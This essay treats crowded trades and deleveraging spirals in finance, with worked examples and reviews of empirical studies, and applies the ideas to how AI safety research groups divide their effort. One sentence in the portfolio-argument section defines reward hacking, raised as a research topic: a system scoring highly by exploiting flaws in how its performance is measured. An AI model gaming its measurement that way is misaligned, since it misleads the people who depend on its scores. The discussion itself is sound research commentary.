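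Real cascades are also more erratic. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, treats a deleveraging spiral as a branching process, the kind of mathematics that also describes epidemics. Each fund that sells pushes a random number of others into selling, and the average of that number is $R_0$. If $R_0$ is below 1, the average cascade has size $1/(1-R_0)$, which matches the formula above. But close to 1 the average is a poor guide, because most cascades are tiny and a few are enormous. The probability of a large cascade of size $S$ is then roughly proportional to

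$$S^{-3/2}\,e^{-(1-R_0)^2 S}$$

At $R_0 = 0.9$, cascades much larger than a hundred funds are very rare. At $R_0 = 0.99$, that threshold rises to ten thousand. Even when $R_0$ is almost 1, most forced sales trigger few or no others, so a market that has absorbed a dozen of them without trouble may still be fragile.

Bouchaud says that $R_0$ depends on how similar the portfolios are and how sensitive the funds are to losses. He admits that it isn't clear why $R_0$ should be close to 1. One possible explanation, from the economist Hyman Minsky, is that people grow complacent in quiet years and take more risk until a crisis occurs. That is plausible, but Bouchaud concedes that researchers have many more stories of this kind than hard evidence.

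### When lenders ask for more

The formula holds $L$ fixed, but in a crisis lenders often reduce it by raising the margin, the part of a position that a trader has to finance with her own money. In an example from Brunnermeier and Pedersen's slides *Market & Funding Liquidity*, a trader buys a share for $100 and borrows $90 against it, so the margin is $10. A short-seller has to hand over $110 in collateral for the share she borrows, so she also ties up $10 of her own money.

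Brunnermeier and Pedersen's full model, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, connects market liquidity and funding liquidity, which people tend to discuss separately. Market liquidity is the ease of trading an asset, which they measure by how far its price is from its fundamental value. Funding liquidity is the ease with which traders can get money.

In the model, customers have needs that would cancel out if they all arrived together, but they don't. One has to sell on Monday, and the natural buyer turns up on Wednesday. Speculators buy on Monday with borrowed money and sell on Wednesday. Their lenders set margins according to how much a position could lose on a bad day, which depends on its volatility. Volatility in turn depends on recent news:

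$$\sigma_{t+1} = \bar{\sigma} + \theta\,\lvert \Delta v_t \rvert$$

Here $\Delta v_t$ is the latest change in the asset's fundamental value, $\bar{\sigma}$ is volatility in quiet times, and $\theta$ sets how much a shock today raises volatility tomorrow.

When a price drops, a lender who knows that the seller was merely in a hurry could lower the margin, because the price will probably recover and the low price is a cushion against further losses. A lender who can't tell a hurried sale from bad news has to allow for bad news, and therefore expects more volatility and raises the margin, even without being foolish or panicky. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call margins "destabilizing" when they can rise as the market becomes less liquid.

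For the ten invented funds, leverage of 5 corresponds to a margin of 20%. After the 2% fall, each fund has $9 million of its investors' money and $49 million of shares, so it has to sell $4 million of shares to return to that leverage. If the lender raises the margin to 25%, $9 million supports only $36 million of shares. Each fund then has to sell $13 million, and the next fall is 2.6% instead of 0.8%.

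Margins do rise sharply in practice. When share prices crashed in October 1987, the margin on one futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. A trader who had already committed all her capital could then keep only a third of her contracts, even if she had lost nothing. Brunnermeier and Pedersen find that margins on S&P 500 futures also rose in the crises of 1990, 1998 and 2007.

They call this feedback the margin spiral, and the feedback from falling prices to further sales the loss spiral. Each makes the other worse, and together the two spirals can give a market two self-sustaining states. In the good state, trading is easy and margins are low enough that speculators can afford to keep it easy. In the bad state, trading is hard and margins are too high for speculators to help. While speculators have plenty of capital, only the good state is possible, and a modest loss changes almost nothing.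 If they lose enough, only the bad state remains and the market drops into it suddenly, possibly after just a small further loss.

They illustrate this with the American mortgage losses of 2007 and 2008, which came to several hundred billion dollars, or about 5% of the value of the stock market. By the time they wrote, shares had lost more than $8 trillion. The difference suggests a spiral, but some of the fall in shares surely reflected investors' expectation of a recession, which would have lowered prices without one.

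The model also explains how trouble spreads between unrelated assets. Speculators put their capital wherever it earns the most per dollar of margin. In equilibrium, this makes the ratio of illiquidity to margin the same for every asset they trade. When their capital runs short, all of those assets become less liquid at once, and the ones with high margins are affected most. This fits how trouble spread from mortgages to shares in August 2007. It also fits a finding by Coughenour and Saad that Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite. Each share on the New York Stock Exchange had an official market-maker, and the liquidity of shares with the same market-making firm moved together more closely than that of other shares. The effect was stronger when the firm had less capital.

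### A fund cannot count the crowd

Each fund knows its own $A$ and $L$ and can estimate $k$ from past trades, but it cannot look up $N$. In his presidential address to the American Finance Association, *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, Stein (2009) argued that this is an important problem for a broad class of quantitative strategies.

How much an investor needs to know about how many others are making the same trade depends on the strategy. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $50 and sees it at $40. If others with the same idea buy first and the price goes to $49, she can see that there is little left to gain without knowing how many of them there are. A momentum fund, which buys shares that have been rising, has no estimate of value to compare with the price. It can't tell from the price rise whether a share rose on good news or because other momentum funds bought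 it.

Suppose good news makes a company worth 10% more, but its share price rises only 6% on the first day. Momentum funds, which buy shares that have been rising, can profit from the remaining 4%. Each expects forty funds to take part and buys enough to move the price by 0.1%. If forty take part, the price ends where it should. If sixty take part, it overshoots by 2 percentage points, and all sixty own an overpriced share that they have reason to buy more of because it has just risen.

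If the sixty funds had known there were sixty of them, each would have bought a third less, and nothing would have gone wrong. The damage comes from misjudging the size of the crowd. Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke extended Stein's model to allow for more complicated beliefs and found that crowding doesn't necessarily cause the sudden crashes to which momentum strategies are prone. This may be because investors who expect a crowd can hold less.

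A fund that could count the others might still borrow too much. When an eleventh fund joins the ten in the first example, the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.44, and a 2% shock grows to about 3.6% instead of 3.3%. Each of the original ten loses roughly an extra $120,000, or $1.2 million between them. The newcomer has no reason to consider these losses when it decides how much to borrow, because other funds bear them.

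*Reconstruction methods for networks* (Squartini, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews attempts to estimate investors' holdings from partial data. According to the paper, knowing every investor's holdings would help regulators stop distress from spreading, but this information is seldom available, partly because of privacy. Researchers instead use entropy maximisation, which finds the least biased estimate that fits the totals they can see.

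This method can misjudge how much portfolios overlap. Suppose two funds have $50 million each and together own $50 million of each of two shares. The least biased guess is that each fund holds $25 million of each share, which makes their portfolios identical. But with the same totals, each fund could equally hold only one of the shares, so that they have nothing in common. Squartini and colleagues acknowledge that such methods assume uniformity, which limits their accuracy when the real network is very uneven, as financial networks often are.

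Crowding can cause trouble even when all traders are informed and none has borrowed. *Trading with the Crowd* (Neuman and Voß, 2023) models traders who must all sell a holding by a deadline and who all see the same forecast of its price. Each sale pushes the price down, but the effect fades with time. Each trader chooses the best selling speed, given what all the others are doing. If the forecast is bad, they all sell faster, which lowers the price further and acts as a second signal reinforcing the forecast. A penalty on holding shares, both during the sale and at the deadline, keeps the model stable. The penalty eventually makes the traders close their positions, and the pressure on the price turns against the forecast.

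In that model, everyone understands where the second signal comes from. An observer who didn't might see the price fall after a bad forecast and take the fall as independent confirmation, even though part of it came from people acting on the forecast.

### One risk rule, many sellers

Firms can also sell together because they follow the same rule. Many banks and funds limit their "value-at-risk", the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small fraction of days. If daily returns follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss that holdings of $A$ should exceed on one day in a hundred is about

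$$\text{VaR} = 2.33\,\sigma A$$

Suppose a firm holds $100 million of shares with a daily standard deviation of 1%, which gives it a value-at-risk of $2.33 million, and its limit is $2.5 million. After a turbulent fortnight, the standard deviation rises to 1.5% and the value-at-risk to $3.5 million. To get back under the limit, the firm has to cut its holdings to about $72 million. This is a forced exit because its traders no longer have permission to hold so much, even if the firm has borrowed nothing and thinks shares have become a bargain.

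The rule is sound for a single firm, but if a hundred firms follow it, a rise in volatility makes them all sell in the same week. Their sales move prices, which raises measured volatility and further lowers the amount each firm may hold. The economists Avinash Persaud, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin have made versions of this argument. The flaw is that each firm treats risk as external, when part of it comes from other firms' responses to the same measurement.

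The firms don't need to own the same things. A bank with shares, an insurer with corporate bonds and a fund with copper could all reach their risk limits in the same bad week, because volatility tends to rise in many markets at once. Firms with no limit of their own may face one indirectly through their lenders, who set margins by value-at-risk in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model.

One reply is that firms apply the rule differently. A firm that estimates volatility from the past thirty days will react to a bad fortnight, while one that uses five years of data will hardly react. An endowment that reviews its portfolio once a year might even buy. These differences protect the market even if some methods are worse than others. If a regulator or an influential consultant persuaded every firm to adopt the most accurate method, each would measure its own risk better, but fewer would be left to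 buy when the others sold.

Rules meant to make firms safer can have a similar effect. *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails* (Zhou, 2010) compares model financial systems with and without a capital requirement, a rule that makes institutions fund a minimum share of their assets with their owners' money. With the requirement, each institution takes less risk, but their fortunes are more closely linked. In practice, this could happen if, for example, the rule favours certain assets and every bank buys more of them. The result means that a regulator can't judge the safety of the whole system by checking the banks one at a time. It doesn't establish that capital requirements do more harm than good, because the model is simplified and static.

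### When every bank diversifies in the same way

The widely accepted advice to spread money over several investments is usually good for a single bank but can backfire for a group of banks. A made-up case with two banks shows how.

There are two kinds of loan, to farms and to shops. In any year, each kind has an 80% chance of losing nothing, a 15% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 5% chance of losing 60%. The losses on the two kinds are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than 18% of its total.

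If one bank lends only to farms and the other only to shops, each has a 20% chance of failing in a given year, and the chance that both fail is 4%. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two kinds of loan, a 30% loss on one kind alone reduces its portfolio by 15%, which it survives. It fails only if either kind loses 60% or both lose 30%, so its chance of failing falls to 12%. But because the two banks now hold the same portfolio, they always fail together, and the chance that both fail rises from 4% to 12%.

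| What the banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of loan each | 20% | 4% |
| The same mix of two kinds | 12% | 12% |
| Different mixes, each of two kinds | 12% | 1.4% |

If only one bank fails, the survivor can take over its customers and buy its loans at a fair price. No bank can do this if both fail, so a double failure costs society more. If a single failure costs 1 and a double failure costs $c$, the expected cost is $0.32 + 0.04c$ when the banks specialise and $0.12c$ when they share a mix. Specialising is therefore better for society if a double failure costs more than four times as much as a single one. Each bank would still choose the mix, since it cares mainly about its own chance of failing, which is 12% with the mix and 20% if it specialises.

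Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, makes a general version of this argument. Diversification lowers each institution's chance of failure but makes a systemic crisis more likely. If such crises have extra costs, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best amount may be arbitrarily low. He extends the analysis to other ways of spreading losses, namely insurance between banks and the integration of financial markets.

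Making individual banks safer may therefore make the system as a whole more dangerous, which is a problem for a regulator who wants fewer bank failures and fewer crises. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes a model of this problem by Nicholas Beale, David Rand and Martin Nowak, whose paper calls it "the Regulator's Dilemma" in its title.

The last row of the table suggests that the two banks can lower the risk of failing together by diversifying differently rather than less. If there are four independent kinds of loan with the same odds, one bank can mix farm and shop loans while the other mixes ship and house loans. Each is as safe as before, and they rarely fail together. This works only if there are enough unrelated things to invest in, and in a deep recession all four kinds of loan may lose money. Someone also has to make sure the mixes differ, because neither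 bank gains by being unlike the other.

### What is left without prices or debt

Removing market prices and debt from the models in turn shows which results could still apply to research organisations.

| Result | Needs a market price? | Needs debt? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss spiral | Yes | Yes |
| Margin spiral | Yes | Yes |
| A crowd amplifies a shared forecast through its own sales | Yes | No |
| A hidden crowd pushes a price too far | Yes | No |
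| A common rule makes firms leave at the same time | No | No |
| Similar diversification makes firms fail together | No | No |

Groups that follow the same rule need only watch the same number to act at the same time. For example, ten research groups might each have a policy of dropping any project that would take longer than the time left before the same published forecast date for advanced AI. If the forecast moves from ten years away to four, all ten drop their six-year projects in the same month. This can happen even if none of them owes money or knows that the other nine have the same policy. If they don't know, each may assume that somebody else is still doing the six-year work.

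But in this case the process stops after one round, because dropping a project doesn't bring the forecast date any closer, whereas selling shares raises volatility and so triggers more selling. A second round would need some other link, such as a group that closes because its main collaborators have left. Bouchaud lists word of mouth among the processes that branching can describe, so $R_0$ can still be defined here as the average number of further groups that leave because one did. Somebody would have to measure it from real departures instead of deriving it from leverage and price impact, and would have to separate the groups that left because others did from those that had only read the same forecast.

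The calculations for the two banks apply only partly to research. A bank with a mixed portfolio can fail because one kind of loan did very badly, even if the other lost nothing, whereas a research group may need only one approach to work. Suppose each approach has an independent 50% chance of being useless, and a group "fails" if none of its approaches work. If two groups each take a different approach, each fails 50% of the time and both fail 25% of the time. If both divide their staff between the same two approaches, each fails 25% of the time, always together with the other. Joint failure is then no more likely than before, though it could be if half a group's staff were often too few to make an approach work. If the groups instead chose two pairs with no overlap, both would fail only about 6% of the time. The value of covering more approaches depends on how much extra harm a joint failure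 does, which is a fixed input in the banking models. In research, it depends on how much a second success adds after the first.

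## Market data on whether crowding predicts losses

Researchers who model a deleveraging spiral can choose how many funds there are and how much they borrow. To test such a model against real markets, researchers first have to identify crowded trades, and it isn't obvious what to look for. Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues point out in *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) that every purchase is also a sale of the same size, so if a rush of buyers makes a trade crowded, the sellers' side should be just as crowded.

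Bouchaud (2021), in *Radical Complexity*, argues that a trade is crowded when the people on one side are more likely to act together than the people on the other. Suppose forty hedge funds buy $1 billion of a company's shares from a hundred thousand small savers. The savers sold for different reasons and won't all want their shares back at the same time, but the funds might all sell at once if they use similar models or borrow from the same banks.

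By this definition, as Bouchaud notes, the most crowded trade is owning shares, which has paid well over the long run despite the crashes. Investors may earn extra returns for accepting the risk of a crowded trade, so evidence that crowded shares sometimes crash isn't enough to show that crowding predicts losses overall.

### Three ways to find a crowd

The most direct way to measure crowding is to look up what funds own. Large investment managers in the United States have to file a list of their US shares every quarter. Chincarini, Lazo Paz and Moneta (2023) divide the value of investors' holdings in a share by the value of that share traded on an average day. The result is roughly how many days the investors would need to sell everything. By this measure, a $300 million holding in a share that trades $15 million a day is more crowded than a $2 billion holding in a share that trades $1 billion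 a day, because it would take twenty days to sell rather than two.

These filings leave out short positions and borrowing, and they show holdings only at the end of each quarter. The August 2007 unwind began and largely reversed between the filings for 30 June and 30 September. A fund that sold in a panic and bought everything back between those dates would show no change in its filings.

Another method infers the crowd from prices. If many funds buy the same rising shares, those shares should move together more than their businesses warrant. Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, applied this to momentum strategies. For each month from 1965 to 2011 they took the tenth of US shares with the best returns over the past year and the tenth with the worst. For the losers they calculated

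$$\text{CoMOM}^L = \frac{1}{N_L}\sum_{i=1}^{N_L}\text{Corr}\left(r_i,\; r_{-i}\;\middle|\;\text{market, size, value}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is share $i$'s weekly return relative to its industry, $r_{-i}$ is the same thing for the rest of the group, and the terms after the bar are common influences that they remove first. "Comomentum" is the average of this figure and the matching one for winners. It averaged 0.092, ranged from 0.037 to 0.241, and was high during the technology boom of the late 1990s.

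This method picks up short-sellers and borrowers without needing anyone's records, but it can't show why people traded. Comomentum also rose in late 2008, when investors, some of whom had reached their risk limits, sold bank shares that had already fallen. Lou and Polk count this selling as a form of momentum trading, although many of the sellers probably had no momentum strategy.

Volpati and colleagues start from the strategy instead. They work out which trades it calls for on a given day and check whether the market's orders lean the same way. An investor who wants to hold $s_{i,t}$ of share $i$ but trades gradually to save costs will actually hold

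$$\pi_{i,t} = A\sum_{t'\le t} s_{i,t'}\,e^{-(t-t')/D}$$

where $A$ sets the size of the portfolio and $D$ sets how slowly it adjusts. The expected trade is the change in $\pi$ since the day before. For about 1,600 US shares from 2011 to 2018, the correlation between momentum's expected trades and the actual balance of orders was only about 0.01 in size. That is still more than chance would produce, and it had been growing since 2012.

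The correlation was also negative. On days when momentum funds should have been buying, impatient traders sold more than they bought. Volpati and colleagues think this is because momentum funds trade patiently, posting an offer to buy and waiting for an impatient seller to accept it. They found the positive correlation they expected in a separate set of records, which labels each institution's order as a purchase or a sale regardless of how it was carried out.

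They also estimate the cost of trading alongside the crowd. Each fund pays for the price impact of all the others, and they roughly calculate that this cost had eliminated nearly all the profit of standard momentum, without any crash or forced sale. They add that less crowded versions were still profitable, a conclusion that favors Capital Fund Management, the investment firm with which they are all affiliated.

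Grants and publications roughly show what research groups work on, much as lists of holdings show what funds own, but research has no equivalent of market prices. Researchers could adapt the order-flow method by working out which projects a published AI forecast implies groups should drop, then checking whether hiring shifted away from those projects.

### What followed crowded periods

Lou and Polk sorted the months into five equal groups by comomentum. A momentum portfolio earned an average of 0.88% a month in the year after the least crowded months, but lost an average of 0.18% a month in the year after the most crowded. The gap was 12.7% over that year, and the second year added about 13% more. They found no such gap between 1927 and 1964, when institutions owned few shares. In recent decades, it was much larger among shares that institutions own heavily. Both results suggest that professional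 investors contributed to the gap.

The portfolio also had more days with losses above 1% after crowded months. Such days made up 22.5% of days in the three months after the most crowded months, compared with 8.4% after the least crowded months.

*Crowded Trades and Tail Risk* (Brown, Howard and Lundblad, 2022) uses the reported holdings of 1,466 US hedge fund managers from 2004 to 2016 (Risk.net, *Study finds ‘significant’ crowding in hedge funds*). It measures crowding in four ways because there is no agreed definition (Swedroe, *Crowded Trades & Tail Risk*). In the 2019 draft, crowded shares earned about 3 percentage points more than uncrowded ones, presumably per year (blog post by mrzepczynski, 2019). But funds with more exposure to crowded shares fell further when the whole industry was in trouble.

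This is what Bouchaud's argument would predict if investors earn extra returns for bearing crash risk. Acadian's *Misplaced Anxiety* goes further, arguing that some overlap is inevitable and can even be healthy if managers handle the risk well. Acadian manages money this way, so it has an obvious interest in saying so, but the higher returns support its argument.

van Kralingen, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2020), in *Crowded trades, market clustering, and price instability*, had records of individual trades by about fifty Dutch banks and investment firms. For each share, they took every pair of firms that traded it and counted the other securities that both firms also traded. They then compared the total with what chance would produce. Shares with more overlap had more extreme price moves, but mainly upward ones. Overlap made large falls more likely only during financial turmoil.

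Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke (2020), in *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns*, look for the same danger in institutions' filings from 1980 to 2015 and do not find it. They label an institution a momentum investor if it has shifted towards recent winners in four consecutive quarters, and they measure crowding in six ways, using the number, size and trading of these institutions. Like Lou and Polk, they find that momentum earns less after crowded periods.

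Lower average returns make bad quarters more common by moving the whole range of outcomes down. Barroso and colleagues therefore tested whether, after crowding, the chance of a very bad quarter rose by more than the chance of a very good one fell. The difference was never statistically significant. They also compared the volatility, lopsidedness and extremeness of returns after crowded and uncrowded quarters. Of 36 comparisons, one pointed to significantly more crash risk after crowded quarters and nine to significantly less. They attribute this to momentum investors noticing danger and leaving early. The crowd tended to shrink after volatile periods, and it seems to have shrunk before the momentum crash of spring 2009.

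| Study | Sign of a crowd | Average returns afterwards | Severe losses afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and Polk | Shares move together | Lower | More days with losses above 1% |
| Brown and colleagues | Hedge funds' holdings | Higher | Larger when the industry is in trouble |
| van Kralingen and colleagues | Overlapping trades | Not tested | More likely only in turmoil |
| Barroso and colleagues | Institutions' holdings and trades | Lower | No more than the lower average explains |

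### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about who belongs to the crowd. Barroso and colleagues count only institutions that follow momentum consistently. Lou and Polk's measure includes anyone whose trades look like momentum, such as a bank that sells falling shares to get under a risk limit. Forced sellers help cause crashes, so a measure that includes them is more likely to predict a crash.

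Some of the increase in bad days that Lou and Polk report may also follow mathematically from higher correlation among the shares. Suppose the average correlation among 200 winning shares rises from 0.05 to 0.15, which is within the range they observed. By the same formula that gave the variance of ten groups' average forecast, the volatility of the shares' average return rises by about 70%. If daily returns follow a bell curve and 8.4% of days used to have a loss above 1%, about 21% now do. That is nearly the whole increase they report, and it would happen whatever made the shares move together. The example overstates the effect, because the extra correlation fades over the following year. But their tests using institutional ownership concern average returns, so they don't show what caused the bad days.

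Barroso and colleagues' result has weaknesses too, and they could easily have missed a moderate effect. An institution that ignored past returns would pass their four-quarter test about 6% of the time by luck, and only about 10% of institutions pass. Many of the institutions they count as momentum investors may therefore not be, which would make any link with crashes harder to find. Their sample also has only about 138 quarters, so the worst 5% is just seven quarters.

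These studies ask different questions. Barroso and colleagues ask whether crowding is dangerous by itself, and they say they didn't study what happens when lenders also withdraw money. Brown and colleagues, and van Kralingen and colleagues, find that crowding is dangerous mainly in times of trouble. These results are compatible and fit the spiral model, in which crowding does no harm until there is a shock for it to amplify. Crowding is probably a better guide to how bad an unwind would be than to when one will come.

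Counting how many AI safety groups share an agenda would therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will move away from it. A prediction would also need some estimate of what could harm those groups at the same time, such as a cut in one large funder's budget.

### Bargain-hunters and trend-followers

Crowding may also affect different strategies in opposite ways. Bouchaud calls a strategy convergent if its trades push prices back towards normal, as buying cheap shares does. The more people buy, the sooner the shares stop being cheap. Momentum strategies are divergent because their trades push prices further in the direction they are already moving. A momentum trader who already owns a share gains when others buy it too, so Bouchaud suggests that crowding could help such strategies "at least up to a point". Crowding stops helping when the cost of trading in the same direction as everyone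 else exceeds the gain.

Lou and Polk's data suggest that crowded trades can be profitable for people who are early. In the year used to rank the shares, winners beat losers by 2.59% a month more in crowded periods than in uncrowded ones. No investor could have collected all of that, because nobody knows at the start of a year which shares will win. People who bought after that year did worse than usual, and within two years the extra gain had gone. A faster version of the strategy, which ranked shares on six months of returns, still made 2.21% in its first month when the trade was crowded.

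The data fit the other half of the claim less well. When Lou and Polk applied their measure to cheap shares, returns were 1.17% a month higher over the two years after crowded periods, with no later reversal. Their explanation is that bargain-hunters, unlike momentum investors, can see from the price when little is left to gain, so they crowd in only when there are plenty of bargains.

Bargain-hunters seem to lose money when the crowd leaves. Bouchaud estimates that if investors took $250 billion out of bargain-hunting strategies over a year, the selling alone would cost a typical market-neutral portfolio about 20%. He thinks something like this happened in 2019 and 2020, though he admits he has no conclusive evidence. The contrarian portfolios of August 2007, which were also convergent, lost money because other funds exited. Convergent strategies are therefore at risk when the crowd leaves,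 and trend-followers if they join late, so the claim that crowding hurts convergent strategies and helps divergent ones is too simple.

### The losses of 2025 and 2026

Between 1 June and 25 July 2025, quantitative funds lost money slowly and steadily while US shares rose by about 8%. Goldman Sachs put the loss at 4.2%, according to MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025). Spread evenly over 38 trading days, that is about 0.11% a day, so the loss may not have looked alarming on any single day. Stock-pickers did not have similar losses.

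MSCI, which sells share indexes and risk models, found that heavily shorted shares had done well while momentum shares and profitable companies lagged. Such a rally in weak companies hurts any fund that shorts them, whether or not the trade is crowded. As more specific evidence of crowding, MSCI found that among the most heavily shorted fifth of shares, those that were also volatile or unprofitable rose by more than its model predicted from adding up the effect of each trait. Correlations among shares at the extremes of several rankings, including momentum, also fell. MSCI takes this to mean funds were reducing crowded positions.

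That explanation is plausible, but a rise in correlations could have supported it too. When funds close the same positions on the same days, they move the prices of those shares together, which should raise correlations while the selling lasts. A fall is consistent with funds leaving the crowded trades gradually, or with their trades having become less alike for some other reason. MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings and published its analysis three months after the losses, so the analysis doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them in May.

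Even less is known about the losses of early January 2026. In a July 2026 Bloomberg article, Justina Lee attributed them, like those of summer 2025, partly to a rally in weak companies. Such a rally can make funds with similar short positions lose money together, but it doesn't show that their own trading made the losses worse.

The evidence for a crowd is stronger in June and July 2026. Momentum had its worst two weeks in more than three years as popular AI shares fell, and this time steadier, cheaper shares rose instead of weak ones. Systematic funds' gain for the year shrank from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% by 8 July, according to Goldman figures in Mackenzie and Cooper's Reuters report, *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*. This means the funds lost 3.1% of their value between those dates. Stock-pickers lost 2.2% over the same period but were still up 15.5% for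 the year.

Goldman also reported that stock-pickers had "aggressively" left AI trades and that hedge funds' leverage was at its lowest in a year, which could reasonably be read as a sign that the worst was over. A week earlier, the bank UBS had warned that leverage in high-momentum shares was still high by the standards of the past two years, and that the unwind could continue. UBS turned out to be right, as hedge funds' losses grew much larger later that month, when Situational Awareness had to sell most of its shares. Both banks' reports could be accurate, because average leverage can fall while a few funds or a few popular shares remain dangerously exposed. But one correct warning doesn't show that such warnings are reliable, and nobody keeps a public count of the false alarms.

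### What prime-broker estimates cannot establish

Goldman's estimates come from its prime brokerage, the part of a bank that lends money and shares to hedge funds and handles their trades. A prime broker sees its clients' short positions and borrowing every day, so its data is much better than quarterly filings in some respects. But it sees only its own clients, and large funds usually spread their business over several banks, so no broker knows a fund's total leverage or the full size of a crowd.

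The published averages can also be hard to reconcile. Lee cites Goldman data in which systematic funds lost 3.1% in five days and then 2.1% in the week to Thursday 2 July. If both losses came after 22 June, they would have cut the year's gain from 14.4% to 8.5%, but Lee gives a gain of about 11.1%. The five days may have begun before 22 June, or the averages may cover different sets of funds. Bloomberg called this the worst run since 2023 and Reuters called it the worst since the previous August because they used different periods.

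An average return can't show why the funds lost money. A 3.1% loss could have occurred because the funds' trades moved prices against one another, or because the funds all happened to own shares that fell for good reason. Funds may also have cut leverage to meet margin calls, to stay within their own risk limits or because they changed their minds about AI. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would need each fund's positions, the time of each trade and the lenders' demands. The banks have much of this data for their own clients, but the public sees mostly averages.

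## Models of how a research field should divide its effort

A crowded trade eventually produces visible losses. A research field has no such signal, so anyone who thinks too many groups are pursuing one approach needs some idea of how many should. Philosophers of science have modeled this problem, and people in AI safety have argued about it in terms borrowed from investing.

### The portfolio argument and an objection

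In 2017, Krakovna made the portfolio argument that safety teams should work under different assumptions. She also listed some assumptions that she thought too few people were exploring. For example, she wanted more work on AI systems made of many separately trained parts and on less popular learning algorithms. She also wanted more experiments on reward hacking, where most work was abstract. Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its performance is measured.

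A later version of the argument holds that each researcher may do best to specialise in the approach she thinks most promising, but that if they all choose the same one, the whole field depends on its success. Advocates of this view cite reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Early safety researchers put much of their effort into it because it seemed the most likely route to advanced AI. Then large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, improved dramatically, and few safety researchers had been working on that kind of system.

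This example shows that a field can concentrate on the wrong thing, but not that a portfolio would have prevented it. Krakovna's list of neglected assumptions doesn't mention language models, and a field can spread its bets only over possibilities that somebody has thought of. Developers later used reinforcement learning heavily to train language models, so some of the early work became relevant again. Dropping reinforcement learning completely when language models took off would have been a similar mistake in the other direction.

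A simpler reason to spread effort is that the field may need several things at once. Suppose a safety method and a law that makes developers use it are each useless without the other. If the chance of a good outcome is proportional to the number of groups working on the method multiplied by the number working on the law, the best way to divide ten groups is five on each, and putting all ten on the method achieves nothing. This argument applies to jobs that depend on each other, and doesn't settle how to divide people between two rival methods for the same job.

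An interpretability researcher (someone who studies the internal workings of AI models) objected to the comparison with finance. Investors dislike variance, so they accept a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one. In AI safety, the goal is to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, and steadiness has no value in itself. The researcher therefore argued that people should work wherever they expect to reduce the risk most, given their skills and how much one more person would add. The researcher guessed that each newcomer to a tiny topic adds more than the last, because research is very hard to do alone, but that each adds less once the topic has grown. If safety work helps only when it is fully mature, putting everyone on one approach could even be correct. The researcher still thought a variety of approaches was probably worthwhile because the field would learn from it.

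*Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on a forum about doing as much good as possible with money and careers, uses compounding to argue for diversification. Its example is a share that each year has a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless. An investor who keeps everything in that share maximises her expected wealth, but she has less than a 1% chance of having anything left after a century. Commenters replied that most charitable work doesn't compound, because its benefits go to other people and aren't reinvested. This is a good reply for a single research result, but it is less convincing for a field's people and reputation, which help the field attract more of both.

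### Ten groups and two approaches

It's true that variance doesn't matter in itself, but spreading effort out can still maximise the chance of success. Suppose ten groups can each work on one of two approaches to a problem, and exactly one approach can work. Everybody agrees that the favourite has a 60% chance of being the right one and the alternative 40%.

If each group on the right approach has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one of $n$ groups solves it is $1-0.8^n$. With all ten groups on the favourite, the overall chance of success is

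$$0.6\,(1-0.8^{10}) = 0.54$$

With six on the favourite and four on the alternative, it is

$$0.6\,(1-0.8^{6}) + 0.4\,(1-0.8^{4}) = 0.68$$

The split is better because a tenth group on the favourite adds only 1.6 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem. If the favourite is right, one of the other nine will probably solve it anyway. The same group would add 8 points by working alone on the alternative. Putting all ten groups on the favourite is best only when it is at least 88% likely to be right.

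Now suppose that an approach needs a critical mass of eight groups, so that success is certain with eight or more on the right approach and impossible with fewer. Putting all ten groups on the favourite gives a 0.6 chance of success, and the six-four split gives zero.

Few kinds of research are likely to go from useless to certain with the arrival of an eighth group. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses a smoother curve, which he adapts from population biology. If an approach reaches its full potential at $m$ groups, then $n$ groups achieve this fraction of it:

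$$\frac{3n^2 - 2n^3/m}{m^2}$$

With $m = 8$, two groups reach 16% of the potential and four reach half.

| Groups on favourite and alternative | Independent 20% chances | Nothing below eight groups | Gradual build-up to eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.68 |

Even with a critical mass of eight groups, the six-four split does best if the build-up is gradual. So needing a critical mass isn't enough reason for a field to concentrate its effort. The threshold also has to be abrupt, or very large compared with the field. With sixteen groups instead of ten, even an abrupt threshold would favour an even split, because both approaches could reach eight.

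No one seems to have measured these curves for AI safety, and they probably differ between kinds of work. Small teams looking for flaws in a model resemble the independent 20% chances, since any one of them might find something important. A campaign for a law is closer to the abrupt threshold, because a bill that falls a few votes short has no effect.

### Why sensible researchers may all choose the favourite

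For returns like those in the first column, Kitcher gives a formula for the best division. If $n$ workers on method $i$ succeed with probability $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$, the best number to put on the better method is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

where $N$ is the total number of workers and $k$ is how quickly the methods respond to effort. In the ten-group example $k$ is 0.223 and $n$ comes to 5.9, which rounds to the six-four split. The formula begins with an even split and moves workers towards the better method according to the ratio of the odds. The move is often small. If the favourite were 80% likely to be right, the best division would still leave two of the ten groups on the alternative.

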